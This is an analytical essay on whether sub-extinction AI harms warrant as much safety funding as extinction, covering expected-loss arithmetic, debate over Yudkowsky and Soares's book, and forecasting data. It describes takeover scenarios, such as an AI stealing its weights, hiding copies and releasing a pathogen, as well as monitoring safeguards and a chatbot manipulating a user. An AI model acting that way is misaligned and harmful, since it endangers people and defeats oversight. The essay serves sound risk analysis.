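# Whether AI harms short of human extinction justify the same investment in safety as extinction itself

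## What is being compared, and what would count as the same investment?

AI safety is the field of research and policy aimed at preventing serious harm from artificial intelligence. Its technical branch works on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers and users intend. A system that pursues other aims is misaligned. Its governance branch covers laws, company rules and international agreements on who may build powerful systems and under what checks. A common argument for funding both is that very capable AI could cause extinction, the death of every human.

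Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold that human extinction would almost certainly follow if anyone built a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the philosophical arguments, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini describe such pessimists as a small group. Other theorists, they write, think catastrophe is unlikely but the risk is worth reducing, and some doubt even that.

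Someone who doesn't believe AI is nearly certain to cause extinction still faces a range of possible outcomes, some of them terrible. They have to decide whether that range warrants as much spending on safety and alignment as extinction would. The question is vague because harms short of extinction range from a week of disruption in one city to the deaths of billions, and "the same investment" can mean at least three things.

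### From a local incident to extinction

California lawmakers have set the threshold for "catastrophic" AI risk lower than the word suggests. Under the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a risk is catastrophic if a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose systems) could materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. According to the State Assembly's analysis of the bill, the damage must come from a single incident. A disaster of that size would devastate the people affected, but the rest of the world would keep functioning.

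A global catastrophe is a disaster that kills a large share of humanity, but writers set very different thresholds. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter, Grey and Segerie (2025) call a risk catastrophic when it affects about 10% of the world's population and recovery remains possible. They count everyone affected, so a collapse in employment could qualify even with few deaths. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley count only events that kill at least 5 billion people, which is 100 million times California's figure of 50. Two people can therefore agree that AI poses a catastrophic risk while thinking of very different events.

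*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a conceptual analysis, uses "irreversible civilizational collapse" for cases in which people survive a global catastrophe but permanently lose the capacity to restore a viable civilisation. A long dark age is not enough, since a society could stay poor for centuries and still recover. In permanent disempowerment, people survive, possibly in large numbers and in comfort, but permanently lose any meaningful influence over where civilisation goes and any realistic means of regaining it. This could result from an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control of the world against people's wishes, or from a slow handover, in which firms and governments delegate one decision after another, each for sensible reasons, until nobody can reverse the arrangement.

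A sub-extinction harm is any harm from AI that leaves some people alive. The term covers both a billion-dollar cyberattack and the death of 7 billion people. An existential catastrophe is an event that permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential, whether or not anyone survives, so the two categories overlap.

| Outcome | Deaths | Permanent? | Do people still shape their future? |
|---|---|---|---|
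| Costly local incident | None, or many in one place | No | Yes |
| Global catastrophe with recovery | Up to billions | No | Yes, once they rebuild |
| Collapse without recovery | Probably billions | Yes | Only within a much poorer world |
| Permanent disempowerment | Possibly few | Yes | No |
| Extinction | Everyone | Yes | Nobody remains |

### Why the outcomes do not form one scale

The number of deaths rises through most of that list, then falls sharply at disempowerment. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore treat existential catastrophe as a family of endpoints. They describe a future by three properties, which need not share a unit: whether humans are alive, how much civilisational capacity they have, and how much agency they have. If eight billion healthy people permanently lost control of their affairs, mortality statistics would not register the loss. A plague that killed most of humanity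 would look far worse in those statistics, but the survivors might still be able to recover. Ranking these two outcomes requires a judgement about the value of self-government, which death counts cannot provide.

The distinction affects the arithmetic too. Sienicki and Sienicki split the probability of an existential outcome into two parts:

P(existential) = P(disaster) × P(existential, given the disaster) + P(existential without a disaster)

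Suppose, with invented numbers, that a civilisation-scale AI disaster has a 10% chance of happening, and that one in five such disasters ends in extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment. The chance of reaching one of those outcomes through a disaster is then 2%. Adding a 3% chance of gradual disempowerment without any disaster brings the total to 5%, and a planner who watches only for disasters would miss most of that. Sienicki and Sienicki offer no estimates, but the identity holds whatever the numbers are. It is useful because it stops people from setting the last term, the chance of gradual disempowerment without a disaster, to zero without noticing.

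Some taxonomies deliberately leave that term out. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report for policymakers, plots 12 scenarios from the literature by severity, meaning how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. It then distinguishes three degrees of lost control. "Deviation" is relatively easy to contain, "bounded" loss can be contained but possibly at great cost, and "strict" loss is illustrated by human extinction. Separating severity from persistence seems right. But a footnote excludes human disempowerment because of its uncertain nature, and the plot uses economic impact as its proxy, so a prosperous population that had permanently lost control would hardly show up on it.

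Permanence is also hard to establish. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives the example of an AI-assisted totalitarian takeover of the world. Someone living shortly afterwards might think the regime very likely to last, but could not know that it would. This uncertainty matters less for funding decisions, because funders act on probabilities. Making such a takeover less likely reduces existential risk, even if nobody can say beforehand which regimes would endure.

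Defining "existential" is a more awkward problem. Greaves explores calling an event existential if it is at least about as bad as premature extinction. This definition is convenient for many purposes, but it can't help anyone find out whether disempowerment is as bad as extinction, because they would need the answer before they could apply the label. Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), classes the permanent and unintentional disempowerment of nearly all humans as an existential catastrophe, but grants that one can question this. Each outcome therefore needs its own argument for how bad it is, whatever it is called.

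### Expected loss and the next dollar

Economists compare outcomes that differ in likelihood and severity by their expected loss, the probability of an outcome multiplied by how bad it would be. A 1% chance of losing 1 billion lives is an expected loss of 10 million lives. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that this formula does not assign an agreed value to humanity's future. They add that it does not imply that every imaginable scenario deserves equal priority, because the quality of the evidence and the other uses of the money still matter.

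Expected loss measures the size of a problem. Somebody with money to spend needs to know how much of the problem a particular programme would remove, and at what price. For a programme that affects several outcomes, the value per dollar is

V = (Δp₁L₁ + Δp₂L₂ + … + ΔpₙLₙ) / C

Here Δp₁ is how much the programme reduces the probability of outcome 1, L₁ is how bad that outcome would be, and C is the cost. The outcomes must not overlap, so a future that ends in extinction counts only as extinction, even though it also ends human agency. Δp is negative for any outcome that the programme makes more likely. For example, a refuge that lets a few thousand people survive a plague that would otherwise kill everyone lowers the probability of extinction and raises the probability of a catastrophe with survivors by the same amount. It saves very few of the people alive at the time, so nearly all of its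 value comes from how much worse extinction is than a catastrophe with survivors.

Shulman and Thornley's main calculation counts a single outcome, a global catastrophe that kills at least five people in every nine. They propose a ten-year American programme against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, costing less than $400 billion, and expect it to cut the chance of such a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Each American's risk of death would therefore fall by at least 0.055 percentage points, which across 330 million people comes to at least 181,500 lives saved in expectation. They convert the lives to dollars with the value of a statistical life, the sum governments use to price small reductions in many people's risk of death. They leave disasters that kill fewer than 5 billion people out of the main calculation and treat preventing them as an extra benefit.

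The weak point is the 0.1 figure, which Shulman and Thornley acknowledge is a judgement. They defend it by imagining many worlds like ours and claiming that the programme would avert a catastrophe in at least one of every 1,000.

The same formula shows why the next dollar need not go to the larger problem. Suppose extinction has a 10% chance of happening and would kill 8 billion people, while a lesser disaster has a 2% chance and would kill 1 billion. The expected losses are 800 million and 20 million lives, so extinction is the larger problem by a factor of 40. But suppose the obvious projects against extinction already have funding, so another $100 million would reduce its probability by only one in a million, while the same sum would reduce the probability of the neglected lesser disaster by one in 10,000. The money would then save an expected 8,000 lives if spent on preventing extinction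 and 100,000 if spent on preventing the lesser disaster.

Marginal value, the good done by the next unit of money or work, changes as funders spend. Once the cheapest ways to guard against the lesser disaster have been funded, preventing extinction may become the better investment. The result also depends on counting only the people who die. If extinction is more than 12.5 times as bad as its death toll implies, because it also prevents all later generations, then preventing it is the better investment from the start. Many longtermists, who hold that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, would put that multiple far higher.

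### Three claims about "the same investment"

The least demanding claim is that safety work is worth funding even if extinction is not certain. The work only has to be worth more than it costs, and a modest chance of a very large loss can be enough for that. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a minister's lecture to economists, argues that prevention can be worth funding even when the chance of extinction is well below 50%. People who think the risk is near zero, or that the work achieves nothing, can still reject the claim. Accepting it settles little about lesser harms, because the argument still depends on the possibility of extinction.

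The claim that sub-extinction harm alone would justify as large a total budget is much stronger. To test it, one would remove extinction from the list of outcomes, keep everything else, and see how much spending is still worth its cost. Shulman and Thornley do not run this test. They argue that a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist one. This shows that the argument can do without the value of people who do not yet exist, but extinction stays in the calculation because their threshold of 5 billion deaths has no upper limit. Someone can ignore future generations and still worry mainly about extinction, or care a great deal about them and worry mainly about permanent disempowerment.

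Total budgets may come out equal because the field has too few useful projects to fund. Suppose extinction would justify spending $500 billion a year and lesser harms $50 billion, but the field has only $10 billion worth of useful projects. Either concern would then justify a $10 billion budget this year. Which harm is worse would affect the total only once the field had more than $50 billion worth of useful projects a year.

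The claim that a dollar spent on preventing either kind of harm does equal good is about the next dollar spent, and it can be true or false whatever the total budgets are. A funder who divides money well keeps moving it to the use where it does more good, until the last dollar does about as much good in both. One budget may still be ten times the other. Two problems might also deserve the same total over a decade but very different sums this year, because one has more good projects ready to start. The claim also assumes that each dollar reduces only one kind of harm. Research that makes AI systems follow instructions more reliably might reduce the chance of both a costly accident and extinction, and its value would then include both reductions.

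### Whose budget

A democratic government answers mainly to citizens who are alive now. Shulman and Thornley argue that it cannot demand extreme sacrifices from them for the sake of people who may never exist, and that a government which tried would lose most of its support. For a government that counts only present lives, extinction is less than twice as bad as a disaster that kills 5 billion people, a much smaller gap than a longtermist would accept. Governments also have a motive to spend too little on preventing either. In the Australian Treasury lecture, the minister describes the survival of the species as a global public good. Every country gains when one country pays for it, so each has reason to wait for the others.

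A philanthropist does not answer to voters and can act on a view that most of them reject. A foundation could, for example, fund refuges beyond what citizens are willing to pay for. Shulman and Thornley class refuges among goods that do little for the present generation but improve humanity's long-term prospects, and they think governments should fund them only as far as citizens are willing.

An AI company profits from its systems' capabilities, while much of the benefit of its safety work goes to others, including rivals. It does have commercial reasons to avoid a recoverable disaster, because victims can sue and customers can leave, but extinction would leave no one to do either. A company that followed only its commercial interest might therefore take some care to prevent a billion-dollar accident but count extinction as no greater a loss than bankruptcy.

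Researchers invest their working lives, which are hard to divide between problems and slow to redirect. Retraining can take years, so the choice of problem depends partly on estimates of when AI of a given power will arrive. It also depends on aptitude. A biologist who has a talent for disease surveillance but none for machine learning may do more good working on AI-assisted pandemics that most people would survive, even if she thinks extinction is the greater danger.

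## Why might powerful AI do great harm without killing everyone?

Harms short of extinction deserve a budget of their own only if powerful AI could do great damage and then either stop or be stopped by people. Yudkowsky and Soares see almost no chance of either. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, regardless of who built it or why. Many of the book's reviewers take the danger seriously but doubt particular steps of the argument, so they expect a wider range of outcomes.

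### The argument for near-certain extinction

The book starts from a forecast that somebody will build superintelligence, though it sets no date. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) lists the reasons for this forecast: nothing in physics makes silicon inferior to brains, some companies openly aim to build superintelligence and expect to profit from it, and AI systems that automate AI research could speed up its development.

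Engineers train a language model rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They arrange billions of numbers in a repetitive structure, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts those numbers for months until the model does well on its training tasks. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, nobody can read the finished numbers and tell what the model will do in an unfamiliar situation. They also argue that training for success produces something that works like wanting. A chess engine protects its queen because doing so helps it win, and they call this "wanting" to win without implying that the engine feels anything.

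Most of the book argues that a system's wants will differ from what its developers trained it for. Its main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, but it did so by giving them a taste for sweet food and sex, and their descendants invented sucralose and contraception. *IABIED Book Review*, a summary of the debate, adds an experiment that the book leaves out. In 2022 researchers trained an AI on a game called CoinRun, always putting the coin at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the AI still went to the end of the level and rarely collected it. Reaching the end and collecting the coin had earned the same reward in training, so training did not favour the intended goal.

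Extinction follows if three more things are true. First, an AI with strange aims has a reason to take the matter and energy people need, because having more of both makes most aims easier to achieve. Second, the AI would win the conflict, because it could think far faster than people, copy itself in minutes and use technology nobody had foreseen. Third, people would not get a second try. Developers can safely test alignment only on systems too weak to kill everyone, just as engineers test a space probe on the ground and cannot fetch it back after launch. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want a treaty that stops all research that could lead to superintelligence.

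### Where the reviewers leave the argument

Some reviewers accept the last steps of the case for extinction but doubt the earlier ones. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* grants that people would lose to a superintelligence that could carry out long-term plans and did not particularly want them to live well. Whether developers would produce such a system is a separate question, and the comparison with evolution may be a poor guide to the answer. Kraus points out that no engineer could pause evolution, check the results and change the test. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), quoted in the *IABIED Book Review*, makes the related objection that evolution could shape behaviour only through the genome, while training adjusts every number in the network directly.

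The objection weakens the comparison but doesn't remove the worry. The same review notes that a common way of training chatbots is also indirect. Developers first build a model of what human raters like, then train the chatbot to give answers that model scores highly. The review also notes that polite behaviour from today's systems may be weak evidence about the behaviour of much more capable ones.

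Other reviewers question the claim that people get only one try. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, argues that the near-certainty of extinction depends on a fast takeoff, a sudden jump from below human ability to far above it. Many safety researchers expect several competing AIs to grow more capable over years, which would give people repeated chances to catch them misbehaving. Scott Alexander, reviewing the book on Astral Codex Ten, finds the same assumption in its long example, the story of an AI called Sable. A new technique makes Sable much more intelligent when it runs on more chips, so it goes from safe to dangerous almost at once.

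Yudkowsky has replied that his argument does not need a fast takeoff. Rob Bensinger, who defends the book and represents the outlook of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, explains why with the analogy of a general who receives one new soldier a day. The army grows smoothly, but testing the general's loyalty while he is too weak for a coup does little to predict what he will do once a coup would succeed.

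The example of the general is a good reply to anyone who thinks gradual progress is safe in itself, but it doesn't show that he will wait for the right day. He may misjudge his strength and attack with half an army, or a rival general may expose him. Gradual progress therefore makes failed attempts more likely, and a failed attempt by a powerful AI could kill a great many people without killing everyone.

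### What the AI can do and what it wants

How severe a disaster becomes depends on the AI's abilities and aims, which can vary independently. In the grid below, "all opposition" includes other AI systems as well as people.

| What the AI wants | It can damage systems | It can cause mass death | It can defeat all opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| To obey a harmful user | Fraud, sabotage, blackouts | A pandemic or war on the scale the user chooses | Lasting rule by the user |
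| Its task, slightly wrong (narrow misalignment) | Costly accidents | Mass death as a side effect, unless somebody interrupts it | Anything from little harm to a takeover, depending on the task |
| Something unrelated to people (indifference) | Theft of money and computing power | Mass death where it helps, restraint while the AI needs workers | Extinction, unless it gains something by sparing people |
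| Something unrelated, with slight concern for people | Theft, perhaps with less damage | Fewer deaths, but also threats and coercion | Survivors without control |
| To harm people (hostility) | Sabotage for its own sake | As many deaths as it can cause | Extinction, or survival in captivity |

AI in the "damage systems" column lacks the means to cause extinction, but its motive still affects how often harm occurs and how easily people can correct it. Collier gives the example of flattering chatbots that draw some users into dependency or even psychosis. This happens because flattery keeps people talking, which makes the product more profitable. Developers can often correct a fault like this, as they largely did with "Sydney", the Microsoft chatbot that tried to break up a journalist's marriage.

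Most of the disasters that would count as global catastrophes fall in the "mass death" column. When the AI obeys a user, the user's aims limit the damage. A terrorist group might want to kill millions of people, but few groups want to die out themselves. This limit is unreliable, because an engineered pandemic could spread further than its makers intended.

An indifferent AI has a reason not to kill everyone while it still needs human labour. In the book's story, an AI called Sable steals its own weights, the numbers that make up the model, and runs hidden copies of itself. It could make a pathogen that kills everybody, but then nobody would maintain the data centres it runs on. Instead it releases a milder one that feels like a cold and, a month later, gives each infected person an average of twelve kinds of cancer. People respond by handing AI systems more computing power and more of the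 economy, and the plague goes on for years. Humanity goes extinct only when Sable can do without human labour. Yudkowsky and Soares chose this story to illustrate extinction, but it includes a long global catastrophe with survivors, and it would have ended there if Sable had stopped improving or if somebody had caught it.

Kraus thinks somebody probably would. In the story, no one suspects an AI of causing the plague, there is no meaningful regulation, and the company tests almost nothing, even though its AI, Sable, can solve the most famous open problem in mathematics. Kraus also lists precautions that would have blocked particular steps, such as tighter security at AI companies and biology laboratories, and cheaper AI models that read everything a more capable one writes.

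In the "defeat all opposition" column, the outcome depends almost entirely on the AI's aims. An AI that faithfully obeyed one person could make that person the permanent ruler of the world, and everyone might survive. Narrow misalignment is harder to place. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, distinguishes two kinds of system that people call goal-directed. A utility maximiser always takes whatever action best serves a fixed measure of success, so almost any resource is useful to it. A weaker system pushes towards its goal in familiar situations without seeking every possible means. Grace imagines an AI that runs a supermarket chain as a good manager would, with plans and forecasts, and never considers manipulating everyone's brains to raise profits. Short-term aims also limit the danger, since someone who cares only about winning their current timed chess game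 has no reason to spend the time gathering resources.

Commercial pressure may favour the more dangerous kind of AI. Grace noted in 2022 that it also works against such systems, since customers do not want a system whose side effects they cannot predict, but she wrote before AI companies put so much work into agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue in *AI Survival Stories* that if a harmless superintelligence flew off into space and left people alone, its makers would have nothing to sell and would build another that stayed.

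An AI can do greater harm as it gains abilities. A system indifferent to people may start by stealing computing power and end by defeating everyone, so the harm people see at one stage is evidence of the harm it could do at the next.

### Would an indifferent AI leave anyone alive?

Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI with no concern for people would kill them even without ill will. It could use the energy in living things. If it left them alone but enclosed the sun to collect its power, the Earth would freeze. People who had built one superintelligence could also build another, and killing them might be easier than watching them forever. Trade would not protect them, because a capable enough AI could turn their atoms into a better trading partner. Soares compares people to horses, whose numbers fell sharply after the car arrived. The rest survive because some people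 like having them around.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied that the argument should be quantified. He guesses that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing humanity, and that keeping the Earth habitable might delay its expansion by about a month. When the gain is so small, even a very weak preference for or against people would outweigh it. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year in total, and human societies would spend far more than that on protecting the environment, treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they do not believe in. Christiano sees many ways an AI could end up caring slightly about the civilisation that made it. He puts the chance that an AI takeover involves billions of deaths at about 50%, and faults Soares for not explaining why it isn't 1%.

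Christiano thinks the most likely cause of deaths is war between powerful AI systems, in which a few days' head start could decide the winner and sparing people would take up valuable time. A weaker AI might also kill many people during a takeover, because it could not otherwise make them harmless or because it had to carry out a threat. Or an AI might have a goal that leaves no room for people, such as turning the Earth into one giant data centre. Christiano gives these reasons more weight than the energy an AI could get from living things.

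His account complicates the hope that Collier and Kraus place in competition. Rival AIs could prevent any one of them from taking over, but if AI systems gained control anyway, rivalry among them would be the most likely reason for people to die.

Soares answered that his essay was only about AIs that are completely indifferent to people. He expects one AI to gain a decisive lead quickly, so he gives little weight to long wars over resources. He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling people, but doubts that this would save anyone. People who set out to preserve nature might redesign it to end the suffering of wild animals. Similarly, an AI that liked something about people might replace them with an improved copy, which Soares counts as killing them. *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, in the book's online supplement, takes the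 same position and warns against inferring that an AI that behaves well 95% of the time is 95% good.

According to the transcript of a podcast interview, Yudkowsky agreed that an AI would need to care about people only a very tiny amount to spare them. But he said that making it care a little is as hard as making it care completely, just as a computer that runs Windows 11 for one second a day still needs all of Windows 11.

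If an AI had no concern at all for people, even a billionth more resources would be reason enough to kill them, and Soares's conclusion would follow. Christiano's calculation shows that a very small preference for sparing them would reverse it. The comparison with Windows assumes that caring a little means holding a complete copy of human values at low strength, but an AI could have a much cruder preference, such as not wanting to destroy the beings it had dealt with. It is uncertain whether a crude preference would still protect living people when a very capable AI acted on it, and the AI could instead have a slight dislike of people.

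The dispute matters less to those who care mainly about who controls the future. Christiano wants people to build a flourishing civilisation, and Soares says he cares mostly about the future of the universe, so both would still see it as a terrible loss if AI took control and spared only a remnant of humanity. Another participant objected that most people care more about whether they and their families will die. If Christiano is right, much of the probability that Yudkowsky and Soares assign to extinction should go to permanent disempowerment instead, and very little of it to a good outcome.

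### Multiplying the chances of escape

Critics often quantify their doubts by listing the points at which people could avoid disaster and multiplying the chances that each one fails. One reviewer of the book lists five such points and estimates the chance that each fails, assuming all the earlier ones have failed.

| What prevents disaster | Chance that it works | Chance that disaster is still ahead |
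|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training avoids catastrophic misalignment | 70% | 27% |
| Better alignment methods succeed | 70% | 8.1% |
| A near miss leads people to shut AI down | 60% | 3.2% |
| The AI cannot defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

The resulting 2.6% is the chance that a misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone, so the chance of extinction alone must be lower. The same reviewer puts the chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways at about 8%.

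The reviewer's figures in the table also imply about a 4.9% chance (8.1% × 60%) of a near miss that leads to a shutdown, nearly double the chance of the final disaster. Some of those near misses would be harmless, such as an AI that tried to seize power inside a test, but others might kill many people.

Cappelen and colleagues do a similar calculation with four "survival stories". Science might fail to produce extremely powerful AI, people might ban it, the AI's aims might give it no reason to destroy humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. If each story has a 50% chance of working after the earlier ones fail, humanity's chance of destruction is 6.25%. At 90% each, it is one in 10,000, and at 10% each, it is about 66%. Cappelen and colleagues reject the one in 10,000 estimate and think the risk is at least 5%. They point out that someone who thinks the first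 two stories have a combined 80% chance of working must give the other two at least a 75% chance if those fail, to keep the risk at 5% or lower.

Here too, "destruction" includes more than extinction. It also covers a drastic and lasting fall in population and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, over a period of a few thousand years. So neither calculation can show how much of the total comes from extinction and how much from harms that leave survivors.

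A common objection is that the safeguards tend to fail together. Multiplying would still be correct if each estimate truly took the earlier failures into account, but it is hard to give estimates that do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that alignment is either easy or hard, with even odds. In the easy world each of four safeguards fails 10% of the time, and in the hard world 90% of the time. Each safeguard then fails half the time on average, and someone who multiplies four halves gets 6.25%. The true figure is

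½ × 0.1⁴ + ½ × 0.9⁴ ≈ 33%

If the first safeguard fails, we are probably in the hard world, where safeguards are more likely to fail, so the chance that the next safeguard fails rises from 50% to 82%.

The five-stage estimate is open to this objection because its reasons for expecting ordinary training and better alignment methods to work are partly the same: steering an AI by rewards and reading its written reasoning. If ordinary training had failed, both techniques would look less reliable. A company that had missed the problem until then might also miss a warning. Cutting the third estimate from 70% to 40% and the fourth from 60% to 30% raises the total from 2.6% to about 9%.

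Bensinger and others also warn against what they call the multiple-stage fallacy, which makes a conclusion look unlikely by dividing the argument for it into enough steps. Multiplying ten steps at 90% each gives 35%, and twenty gives 12%, even if the last ten only restate the first ten. People are rarely willing to assign a step 99%, so a longer list nearly always gives a lower probability.

The method can also make survival look unlikely if the steps listed are those needed to survive. Cappelen and colleagues observe that keeping dangerous AI under control for thousands of years requires repeated success, and small risks accumulate. With a risk of 0.1% a year, the chance of lasting 1,000 years is about 37%. Listing the steps to disaster instead makes disaster look unlikely, so the choice of list can affect the estimate more than the evidence does.

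The exercise still helps show where people disagree, for example about the chance of a shutdown. The reviewer expects that an AI taking over a city would turn countries against AI, much as Chernobyl turned countries against nuclear power. Cappelen and colleagues also cite nuclear accidents, but note that cars kill over a million people a year and nobody bans them. They think an accident leads to a ban only if it is large, clearly due to AI, and hard to blame on a fault that engineers could fix. Small accidents are likely but change little, and those large enough that they could change policy are less likely.

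None of these criticisms shows that the full disaster is nearly certain. To reach 95% with five stages, someone must be about 99% sure of failure at each stage, given the earlier failures. But the criticisms do make it hard to treat a figure as low as 2.6% as more than one person's guess. Alexander, who puts the risk below 25%, thinks the full disaster has at least a 5 to 10% chance of happening within a decade under almost any reasonable assumptions.

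### Whether partial measures reduce the risk

The philosopher William MacAskill, who also reviewed the book, considers the risk of an AI takeover high but not extreme, perhaps 1% to 40%, with his own figure at the lower end. He thinks many technical and political measures would each help a little, and that people should therefore pursue most of them at once, including ways to slow AI's automation of its own improvement. He worries that a message of near-certain death leads people to neglect cheap measures, accept a dangerous concentration of power or give up. He recalls talking to someone who could have doubled philanthropic spending on AI safety but dismissed the subject, because they took "AI safety" to mean stopping AI and thought this would never happen.

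Bensinger first thought MacAskill was telling governments not to act. He wrote that even a 10% risk should cause alarm, since nobody would put their family on a plane with a one in ten chance of crashing. Other researchers told him that he had misread the review. He replied that, if they were right, he and MacAskill agreed on most of the important policy questions, and he cared far less about the exact size of the risk. MacAskill later confirmed the misreading. He wants society to have the option of slowing AI down, supports monitoring large computing facilities, and expects people to mishandle the future even if alignment succeeds.

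They still disagree about what moderate work achieves. According to Alexander, MIRI thinks partial measures are like wearing a hard hat against an asteroid. Bensinger thinks alignment researchers mostly produce shallow patches, which hide a fault without removing its cause and will fail in a superintelligence. He expects little from AI assistants, which may be as stumped as their users, confidently wrong or unwilling to help. He also thinks more time would barely improve the odds, just as alchemists would have been hardly closer to making gold after ten years than after one.

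MacAskill replies that people who share Bensinger's view call current work insufficient rather than irrelevant. If it is only insufficient, he asks, how can anyone be confident that nothing short of a worldwide halt would reduce the risk even slightly? One commenter asked in return why anyone should be confident that the work would be enough to make a halt unnecessary.

MacAskill's question is the better one for a funder, because a measure is worth something if it lowers the probability of disaster at all, even if the total risk stays high. Suppose a programme makes one of the four safeguards described by Cappelen and colleagues 10 percentage points less likely to fail. If each safeguard has a 90% chance of failing, the programme lowers the risk of destruction by 7.3 percentage points. The reduction is 1.25 points if each has a 50% chance of failing, and 0.01 points if each has a 10% chance.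 In this model, partial work reduces the risk most when pessimism is warranted, because the other safeguards will probably fail.

To reject partial measures, Bensinger therefore has to claim that they don't change the failure rates. He may be right about superintelligence, but few people could be sure of it. If a funder finds the two views equally likely, and thinks a programme would cut the risk by 2 percentage points if MacAskill is right and by nothing if Bensinger is right, they should expect it to cut the risk by 1 percentage point.

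That calculation fails if partial measures make a halt less likely. Cappelen and colleagues describe a scenario in which a safety technique stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030, and nobody feels the need for a ban. In 2040, a stronger AI defeats the same technique and destroys humanity. MacAskill sees risks in a halt too, since stopping the leading companies would let others catch up and could mean more companies competing when work resumed.

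Evidence could narrow the disagreement if both sides said beforehand what they expected. Bensinger asks those who hope AI will help solve alignment what result would convince them that the plan was failing, and whether that result would come early enough for governments to act. In his reply, MacAskill does not name such a result.

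## How likely are lesser catastrophes compared with extinction?

Many estimates of AI risk give one probability for extinction and permanent disempowerment together, so they don't show how likely each is. A few forecasters have estimated the probability of different levels of harm separately, which allows a comparison. Their estimates for lesser catastrophes usually include extinction. For example, a disaster that kills everyone also counts as one that kills at least a tenth of humanity. If catastrophe defined this way is four times as likely as extinction, a catastrophe with survivors is three times as likely as extinction.

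### From a tenth of humanity to everyone

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, mostly about geopolitics and economics. They made forecasts, argued about them in teams and revised them. The institute offered prizes for good written reasons. Because forecasts for 2100 can't be checked yet, it also rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers.

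The tournament defined an AI catastrophe as one that kills more than 10% of people within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. A few thousand people could therefore survive an event that it counted as extinction. Hadshar and the institute give the median forecasts below, and the last column shows the ratio of the two.

| Forecasters | By | AI kills over 10% of people | AI causes extinction | Ratio |
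|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 2030 | 0.35% | 0.02% | 18 to 1 |
| AI experts | 2050 | 5% | 1.1% | 4.5 to 1 |
| AI experts | 2100 | 12% | 3% | 4 to 1 |
| Superforecasters | 2030 | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 100 to 1 |
| Superforecasters | 2050 | 0.73% | 0.03% | 24 to 1 |
| Superforecasters | 2100 | 2.13% | 0.38% | 5.6 to 1 |

The experts thought extinction by 2100 was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did, but their ratios of catastrophe risk to extinction risk for that year are close, at 4 and 5.6 respectively. The two groups disagreed much more about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe than about how likely a catastrophe is to kill everyone. Both ratios fall over time. One plausible reason is that AI able to kill 800 million people would arrive before AI able to kill 8 billion, so an early disaster is more likely to leave survivors.

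Superforecasters thought a nuclear or disease catastrophe was much less likely than an AI catastrophe to end in extinction. They put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4% and of extinction from nuclear war at 0.074%, a ratio of 54 to 1. For natural and engineered diseases together, the ratio was 150 to 1. They thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but AI was five times as likely to kill everyone. Someone who reasons about AI by analogy with wars and plagues will probably underestimate how much of the risk is extinction.

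The participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave higher ratios of catastrophe to extinction. Among the top fifth of superforecasters, the medians for 2100 were 1.82% for catastrophe and 0.088% for extinction, or 21 to 1. Among the top fifth of AI experts, they were 3% and 0.24%, or about 12 to 1, but that group had only five people. Hadshar cautions that nobody has established whether people with this skill also forecast more accurately over decades. Superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters' answers, which may only mean that they had discussed these subjects together before.

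The medians for all the AI experts come from about 30 people, who may not represent their field. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* noted that 42% of the tournament's experts and 9% of its superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

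A more serious problem, covered in the same discussion, is that the answer format can change people's estimates. In a separate survey, the institute asked members of the public about extinction either in percentages or in odds, such as "1 in 1,000". Those who answered in odds gave estimates about a million times lower. An employee of the institute replied that the effect was probably smaller among tournament participants, who were more used to thinking about probabilities or had already formed a view. Even a much smaller effect would matter for the ratio, though, because people who answer in percentages may be reluctant to go far below 1%, which would raise their estimates for extinction more than for catastrophe. The ratio of catastrophe to extinction in their actual beliefs would then be higher than the table shows.

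The participants' record so far doesn't show whether to trust the experts or the superforecasters. By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. These were short-range questions about matters such as renewable energy and AI benchmarks. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did about equally well on them. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views.

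### Disasters far below a global catastrophe

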